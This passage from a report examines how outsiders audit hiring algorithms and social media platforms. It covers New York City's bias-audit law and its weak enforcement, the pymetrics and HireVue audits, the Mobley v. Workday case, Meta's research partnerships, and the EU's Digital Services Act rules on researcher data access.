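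Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some vendors, and covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The researchers could find only 13 successors from 2024 to the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year the software remains in use. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

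Three-quarters of the reports used historical records, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the software. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which tends to give every large group an impact ratio close to 1 whatever the software does. Another auditor's test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

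Reports based on historical records often did not show how many of those records came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from different employers. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably shared some of the same analyses. Pooling records from several employers would explain this and is legal, but it means that the figures JetBlue posted may include applicants to other employers, such as Citizens, a bank.

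Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios rather than audits, and found that 96% of 386 were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Even if only 4% of ratios are low, many audits will contain one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

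In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied their limits to the audits that counted the unknown applicants and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, which the researchers consider unlikely. It fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. The lower figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

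Auditors did not always follow the formula either. It compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, so an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Those auditors had used a different comparison group, generally because they interpreted the rule differently. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

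### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The person who answered one call advised the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Few applicants would have known to call, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not send the notice that would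 tell them it uses the software.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

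The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department missed faults in documents anyone could read. It does not show how many employers broke the law, because the 17 are only potential violations and all 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the ACLU. Those lists left out employers that published nothing. To look for such employers, the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that might use or sell such software. The department had not routinely followed up such leads.

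In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Its claim about non-compliance is weak because it had looked only at complaints, which it rarely received, and at companies that had already published an audit. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

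Sources disagree about whether the department could do more under the existing law. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's office concluded that it has that power but rarely uses it. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

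Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale reported in November that the department had gained money, staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Much of the department's early work under Levine has concerned pricing and subscriptions, though algorithmic decision-making is also among its priorities. In a speech in the autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

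## Audits commissioned by hiring-software vendors, and evidence obtained in court

Some vendors of hiring software paid for audits before New York City's Local Law 144 required them. In 2020, university researchers audited pymetrics and a consulting firm audited HireVue. A vendor that commissions an audit can share far more than the law requires, including source code, but it also helps decide what the auditor examines. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a vendor to produce evidence. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in California, shows how much evidence this yields.

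### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics screened job applicants by having them play short online games. An employer's best people in a role, usually 50 to 100 of them, played first, and pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like them. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. It claimed that it never released a model with an impact ratio below 0.8 in this test.

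*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University checked that claim in summer 2020. The university and pymetrics had agreed on five questions in advance.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Read the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
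| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | Read the code and inspected the training data | No |
| Can bad training data get a biased model past the test? | Fed the code manipulated data about employees | They found no way to do it |
| Can careless or malicious staff release a biased model? | Examined the review process | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist reviews each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
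| Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the test? | Filled in missing game results by other methods and repeated the test | Gaps in the data differed between groups, but the model still passed |

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. They had seen internal manuals, the source code and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from finished projects for clients. pymetrics itself drew five of the seven at random from the previous six months. Only one notebook came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided. At the end, they watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the company used the code they had read.

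pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. Wilson and colleagues had considered working for free, but thought this would set a precedent that few other auditors could afford to follow. They had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, and could not disclose code, data or manuals. Otherwise they had the final say over what they published. They also kept their tests secret from the company. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

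These terms gave the auditors good protection against pressure over their findings, but the audit's scope was narrow. The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, which New York's rules now cover. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. pymetrics showed them validation studies in confidence, and they urged the company to publish the results.

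The auditors also assumed that pymetrics had given them representative material. They couldn't check whether the bias group resembled the people who apply for a particular job, and relied partly on an internal pymetrics study for reassurance. They said they were also less concerned because pymetrics re-tested its released models on real applicants, but the audit didn't cover those re-tests.

### What real applicants' records showed

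Other researchers later obtained real applicants' records. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all the records, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

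The results were worse when calculated separately for each position. The impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8, by a statistically significant margin, in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. Black applicants sent about 40,000 applications to these positions, a quarter of all the applications they submitted. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had such a ratio. About 60% of all applicants had no recorded race, so many positions could not be tested.

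The Northeastern auditors did not necessarily make a mistake, because a model can pass on a bias group with equal numbers from each racial group, drawn from many countries and occupations, and still fail on the applicants for one job. Wilson and colleagues verified that pymetrics ran the test it described, while Bommasani and colleagues measured whether applicants got the result that the test was supposed to ensure. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

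The records also showed that pymetrics recommended 4% of the people who applied for ten positions for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions for each position were independent. An audit of a single employer could not have found this, because it required records from many employers.

### The HireVue audit

HireVue, which sells video-interview software, hired ORCAA for an audit. ORCAA is the consulting firm of Cathy O'Neil, who has since defended black-box auditing. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for students and others early in their careers. The software analysed recorded answers and game results to score each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

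ORCAA described its method as "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail. It then ranked their concerns, read HireVue's documents and agreed on steps to address the most pressing concerns. The report describes no tests that ORCAA ran on the software and contains no impact ratios for it.

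The conversation did reveal that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main reason was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. The report gives no figures on how the affected candidates scored afterwards.

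ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but gave several warnings. It had not covered the assessments that HireVue builds for individual customers, and it had taken HireVue's word that the company had made the promised changes. HireVue had also chosen the case to be examined, after ORCAA encouraged it to pick a challenging one. ORCAA warned that this case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

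HireVue published the results in January 2021. Its press release (HireVue, 2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case", which contradicts ORCAA's warning. A critic who had read the report, in an article reposted on a blog by Low (2021), accused the company of using a partial quotation to suggest that ORCAA had broadly cleared HireVue's many assessments of bias. The critic was right on this point, as anyone could confirm by comparing the release with the report. ORCAA did not distribute the report itself, and *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed readers to HireVue for a copy.

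HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Fortune (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021) that the company was always looking for bias in its data and discarded datasets that led to disparities. ORCAA thought HireVue deserved credit for volunteering for an independent audit, since most companies never commission one.

HireVue did commission another audit, from the psychologist Richard Landers, who interviewed its scientists and read nearly 1,000 pages of documents. Landers recommended checking each assessment for adverse impact on the customer's own applicants after it goes into use. HireVue replied that it had introduced such checks "when technically feasible". The position-by-position results at pymetrics suggest that Landers's recommendation was the most important from either audit.

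### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and that every one rejected him, sometimes within hours. The judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Workday denies wrongdoing and argues that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

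Federal discrimination law mainly applies to employers, so Mobley first had to show that he could sue a vendor. The court accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers because the employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which is like a class action except that people must opt in. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's platform had denied an employment recommendation since September 2020, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. The preliminary certification of the group required little proof. It allows discovery across the group, after which the employer usually asks the court to break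 up the group and the judge examines the evidence more closely, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony relevant to the claims. A judge can order a party to comply and punish it for refusing. The parties can also subpoena outsiders, such as the employers that used the software. An auditor working under contract has none of these powers.

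Judge Lin granted the plaintiffs some of what they wanted by ordering Workday to list the customers that had enabled its AI features. Without such a list, people invited to join the case could not know whether they had applied to an employer that used the features. HR Dive reported that Workday had tried to exclude applicants screened by HiredScore, a product it acquired in 2024.

The plaintiffs failed to get the evidence that would have helped them most. In May 2026 the magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled on three requests, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*:

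- **Workday's own bias tests.** The company could withhold them under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice.
- **Customers' records of applicants.** The plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled them. Its contracts let it release a customer's data under a court order, but it had no right to obtain the data on demand.
- **Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce and hiring.** Beeler ordered the company to produce these because it uses the same AI tools as its customers.

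The first ruling lets a company tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. Workday had published a fact sheet mentioning its tests, and Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege. The following month, Workday said that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (The American Bazaar). Nobody outside Workday can check that statement against the test results. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep it privileged.

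The second ruling left the plaintiffs caught between Workday and the employers, some of which had responded to subpoenas by telling them to get the records from Workday. New York's auditors had complained of a similar problem, but they could at least decline an audit if nobody produced the data.

### Where the case stands

In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes of applicants, and on 10 November Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

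Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery did not include it. Workday also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the case. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

Workday also argues from the plaintiffs' written statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is very weak evidence of the software's effect. People join a case like this because employers turned them down, so their outcomes would look alike at both kinds of employer even if the software had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. Measuring the effect also requires the records of successful applicants.

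Even when discovery produces good evidence, the public may never see it. A protective order in the case restricts the use of confidential material, and if the parties settle, the evidence may stay in their lawyers' files. The plaintiffs also have to pay lawyers and experts for years before they know what the records contain. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the case has not produced any public statistics comparing how Workday's tools treat older and younger applicants.

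### What each route established

Of these efforts, only the study of pymetrics' records showed outsiders how often hiring software recommended different groups for the same job. The Northeastern audit established that pymetrics' code carried out the test the company advertised. The HireVue audit described the concerns of the people ORCAA interviewed and what HireVue promised to do about them, but it included no results that readers could recalculate. The lawsuit forced Workday to identify the customers that used its AI features, which neither voluntary audit could have made an unwilling vendor do.

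Voluntary sharing was the most informative route to data, but also the easiest for the vendor to close. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues the records under an agreement that either side could end with 30 days' notice. The company could require them to remove confidential information from a paper, but could not veto their findings. They had to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement's end, so anyone who wants to repeat the analysis will have to ask the company again. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

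## Meta's research partnerships and outsiders who collect platform data themselves

Like pymetrics, Meta has shared data with outside researchers by agreement. The company, called Facebook until October 2021, has made such agreements with dozens of academics since 2018. Outsiders have twice used one set of the company's data to find a problem in research based on another set. Other researchers have collected data from social media platforms without asking permission, and the companies' lawyers have contacted some of them.

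### Social Science One

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. A few days later, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford began designing a safer way for Facebook to share data.

In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) argue that a company may give a researcher full access to its data or the freedom to publish without its approval, but not both. They proposed splitting the two between separate groups. A few senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook and give up the right to publish from it. They would then choose outside researchers, who would receive selected data and publish freely. Eight charitable foundations with differing politics would provide the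 funding. If Facebook withheld something the senior academics needed, they would have to say so publicly. King and Persily named the organisation Social Science One.

Facebook promised in July 2018 to release data on the links its users shared. King and Persily expected this to take two months, but it took twenty. In August 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* reported that the 83 scholars chosen for funding had received only part of the data they had been told to expect, and that some could not complete their projects. That December, Social Science One's European Advisory Committee said in its *Public statement*, which King and Persily also signed, that funders had begun to withdraw. The committee also asked public authorities to help arrange independent checks of platform data, because every finding depended on trusting that the data were complete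 and accurate.

Privacy concerns caused most of the delay. Facebook sometimes held that European law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred researchers from analysing individuals' data, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

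The compromise was differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. In the standard definition, a method has this property if, for every possible result,

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The smaller the number ε, the less anyone can learn about her.

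Noise distorts research, but researchers can correct for it if they know how large it is. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly clicks on a link predict comments on it. The true click counts have a standard deviation of 100, and Facebook adds noise with a standard deviation of 50. The estimated effect then shrinks to 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8 of its true size, so she divides her estimate by 0.8 to correct it. King and Persily likened working with corrected data to working with a large sample instead of the full dataset.

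Facebook released the dataset in February 2020. It covered 38 million links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times, with over 10 trillion numbers on who had viewed, shared and reacted to them. Facebook gave it to 60 researchers at 30 universities, according to *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* (Nayak, 2020).

### The missing half of US users

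Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had signed the 2019 protest. In 2021 he found that the dataset did not match figures on top posts that Facebook had published that August, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook had left out about half of its US users, those with no detectable political leaning. The company called this a technical error and apologised to about three dozen researchers on a monthly call. Researchers told The Independent that they had lost months of work. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a notice to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that their results described only the half with detectable leanings.

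In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how much the error changed one study's results. The share of clicks that went to fake news was 10% in the original data and 7% in the corrected data, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. This is some evidence against the suspicion one researcher voiced at the time that the company was deliberately undermining the research.

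The documented limit of 100 public shares distorted the data more than the error did. In a separate panel run by Nielsen, a media-measurement company, fake news made up only 2.5% of all clicks from Facebook, but 7% once Allen and colleagues restricted the panel to links in Facebook's dataset. Researchers knew about the limit and could look for outside data to correct for it, but for about a year and a half none of them knew about the missing users.

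### The 2020 election studies

By then a second partnership was under way. In August 2020 Facebook (2020) announced studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans' political attitudes during the presidential election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who both chaired committees at Social Science One, led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. The two sides divided the work as follows.

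| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Design | The academics decided, but Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test |
| Analysis | Only Meta's staff handled raw data on individuals; the academics checked the code and sometimes watched it run on a shared screen |
| Money | Meta paid for the studies, and the academics took no pay from it |
| Text and conclusions | The lead academics had the final say |
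| Publication | Meta could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but could not block a result |

The academics also registered their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data, which makes it hard to drop an unwelcome result without anyone noticing. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. The partners recruited nearly 200,000 participants, according to *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

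The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not change substantially.

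*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures of attitudes, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Nyhan and colleagues cautioned that a three-month experiment cannot capture the effects of years on Facebook.

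In a third experiment, removing reshared posts left polarisation unchanged and lowered users' political knowledge. According to the fourth paper, the political news US users saw in 2020 was highly segregated by ideology, and most misinformation came from sources with conservative audiences.

Later papers have taken a long time to appear. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, came out in March 2026, more than five years after the election. The researchers removed political adverts from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users they studied, and found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or knowledge.

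### "Independence by permission"

The partners invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project. Wagner watched more than 500 hours of meetings and did 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that nobody should copy the arrangement because it gave the academics "independence by permission".

Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta had refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise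 question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Outsiders who don't know what data exist will often fail to ask a precise enough question.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first, having told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, so the advice was reasonable whatever the motive. As a result, the first round of headlines largely cleared Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* both objected that this went beyond the findings.

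### The emergency changes to the news feed

Around the 2020 election, while the experiments were running, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed, many of them meant to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. The control group in the study by Guess and colleagues was supposed to represent Facebook's normal feed, but for part of the study it received a feed with these temporary changes.

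In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of the temporary changes with the links dataset from Social Science One. They used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to classify more than a thousand news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and counted how often users viewed links to each. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of this gap may have come from the temporary changes.

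The experiment lasted 91 days, and 51 of them fell on or after 3 November. If the changes cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24% on those 51 days, they cut its average over the whole experiment by about 13%. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. To explain the entire gap, the changes would have had to cut the share by 73% on those days. This rough calculation weights every day equally and treats the two studies' measures as interchangeable, although Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users with repeated misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets. A surge of election rumours may also have hidden part of the effect. Even so, the ordinary algorithm probably showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the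 paper reported.

The finding on attitudes is harder to adjust. The post-election surveys that measured attitudes during the experiments ran in November and December 2020, while the cautious feed was probably in use. The experiment therefore shows that replacing that feed with a chronological one made little difference to people's politics, but it is much weaker evidence about the feed Facebook normally uses.

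*Science* published the criticism as a letter in September 2024, along with *Context matters in social media*, an editorial by its editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024). Thorp told The Wall Street Journal that no correction was warranted, but that people citing the paper before the 2024 election should know of the concern. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

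Even if Meta told the researchers about the break-glass changes, none of the original papers explicitly mentioned them, according to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*. The reply responds to *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), in which two members of the academic team reject the charge that they let Meta control how they coded their variables. Each side is partly right about this. The academics chose their variables, but Nyhan and colleagues, for example, relied on an internal Facebook program to classify people as liberal or conservative.

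Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm, although the academics had registered their plans in advance. The dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues could estimate the changes' combined effect only because an older Meta dataset happened to cover the same months, and they noted that Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022.

### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

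CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016, offered another way to check what Meta said. It tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram and counted their likes, comments and shares, and journalists used it heavily. In July 2020 the reporter Kevin Roose began a Twitter feed of the ten best-performing links on Facebook each day. Zuckerman (2021) recounts in *What content is popular on Facebook?* that most came from right-wing commentators and outlets such as Dan Bongino, Ben Shapiro and Fox News. Facebook objected that reactions are a poor guide to what people see, and in August 2021 it began publishing its own list of the most widely viewed content.

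Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some better data, including the number of times users viewed a post, which CrowdTangle never offered. But fewer people are allowed to use it. Meta opened the library to researchers at universities and non-profit research institutions, a rule that excluded most commercial newsrooms. Researchers apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan. Once approved, they do most of their analysis inside a controlled online environment and can download only some of the data.

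Two former CrowdTangle employees contributed to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), a proposed framework for access to public platform data. In the European Union, some researchers now have a legal right to this data.

### Collecting data without permission

Outsiders can get data that a platform has not selected by paying or persuading its users to share what they see. The Markup, a news organisation, did this with a panel of Facebook users whose feeds it recorded. In *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021), it used the panel to check Facebook's list of widely viewed content. The list was accurate, and The Markup got a similar top 20 when it counted how many people saw each website, as Facebook had. But that measure hid how often each website appeared. When The Markup counted appearances instead, many sensationalist news and opinion sites ranked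 above mainstream news.

Researchers can also run experiments without the platform's help, by using a browser add-on to reorder the posts on a volunteer's screen. In a 2025 experiment on X, researchers used one to move hostile partisan posts up or down, and people's feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) introduces a commentary on the experiment by Jenny Allen and Tucker, who co-led the academic side of the Meta studies.

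Another team studied X's feed without the company's involvement and found that the algorithm moved users' opinions to the right, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. The researchers suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect, which would explain why switching it off in the Meta experiments changed so little. X and Facebook differ in too many ways for the X result to refute Meta's.

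Researchers can collect data without volunteers by creating automated test accounts, having them follow chosen accounts and recording what the platform recommends. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used this method to audit Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections. Test accounts are a form of black-box access, with the usual weakness that an invented user may not behave like a real one. Scraping, in which a program copies public pages in bulk, captures what real people post but usually not who saw it.

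### Meta against NYU, and X against its critics

Platforms argue that this data collection threatens privacy. The argument has some merit, because a user who shares her feed with a researcher also shares posts by friends who never agreed to it. Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, platforms have also been wary of having to justify letting an academic collect such data.

Facebook used this argument against the Ad Observatory, a project at New York University. Thousands of volunteers had installed its browser add-on, which copied the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues used the data to find political adverts missing from Facebook's public Ad Library. Facebook ordered them to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and to the Ad Library's data service.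 The company said the add-on collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy obligations to the FTC.

Neither reason held up well. The people who had not consented were advertisers, whose names appear on their adverts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the add-on's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. But the FTC did not order Facebook to restore the accounts, and no court ruled on the dispute.

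X did go to court, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform, based partly on scraped posts. In July 2023 X's lawyers sent the group a letter threatening to sue, which the group's lawyer called "ridiculous", according to Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 7/31*. X sued on 31 July. It accused the group of breaking X's terms of service by scraping and of using another organisation's login to get into a commercial database of posts. X asked for the tens of millions of dollars it said it had lost when advertisers left.

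Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Breyer held that X could not use a contract claim to recover money it had lost because advertisers read the reports. X appealed.

The ruling gives researchers only limited protection, because Breyer decided that X could not claim these losses for scraping, not that scraping X is lawful. Since November 2024, X's terms of service have required anyone who views or collects more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 per million, so the company can sue for a sum that does not depend on what the researcher publishes.

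## The European Union's legal right to platform data

Meta decided what data to give its academic partners. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which entered into force in November 2022, takes part of that decision away from the largest platforms and search engines by legally requiring them to give researchers access to data. The requirement applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated them. New designations in August 2026 brought the number of designated companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

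### Regulators, public data and non-public data

Article 40 of the Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, has separate rules for regulators, researchers who want public data, and researchers who want non-public data.

Regulators have the broadest rights. The Commission can demand any data it needs to check whether a platform is obeying the Act. The Act's national regulator in the country where the platform has its main EU office, called the Digital Services Coordinator, can do the same. Both can also make the platform explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. They may use the data only to check compliance.

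Article 40(12) covers data already visible on the platform, such as public posts. Platforms must give researchers these data without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. The researchers don't have to belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study "systemic risks" in the EU. They apply directly to the platform, which therefore makes the first decision on each application. A coordinator cannot make the request for them, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator.

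Article 40(4) opens non-public data only to "vetted researchers", whom a coordinator approves for one specific project. They must meet the conditions for accessing public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. A campaign group can qualify if it conducts scientific research as part of its public-interest mission. Researchers outside the EU can also apply.

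### One request, step by step

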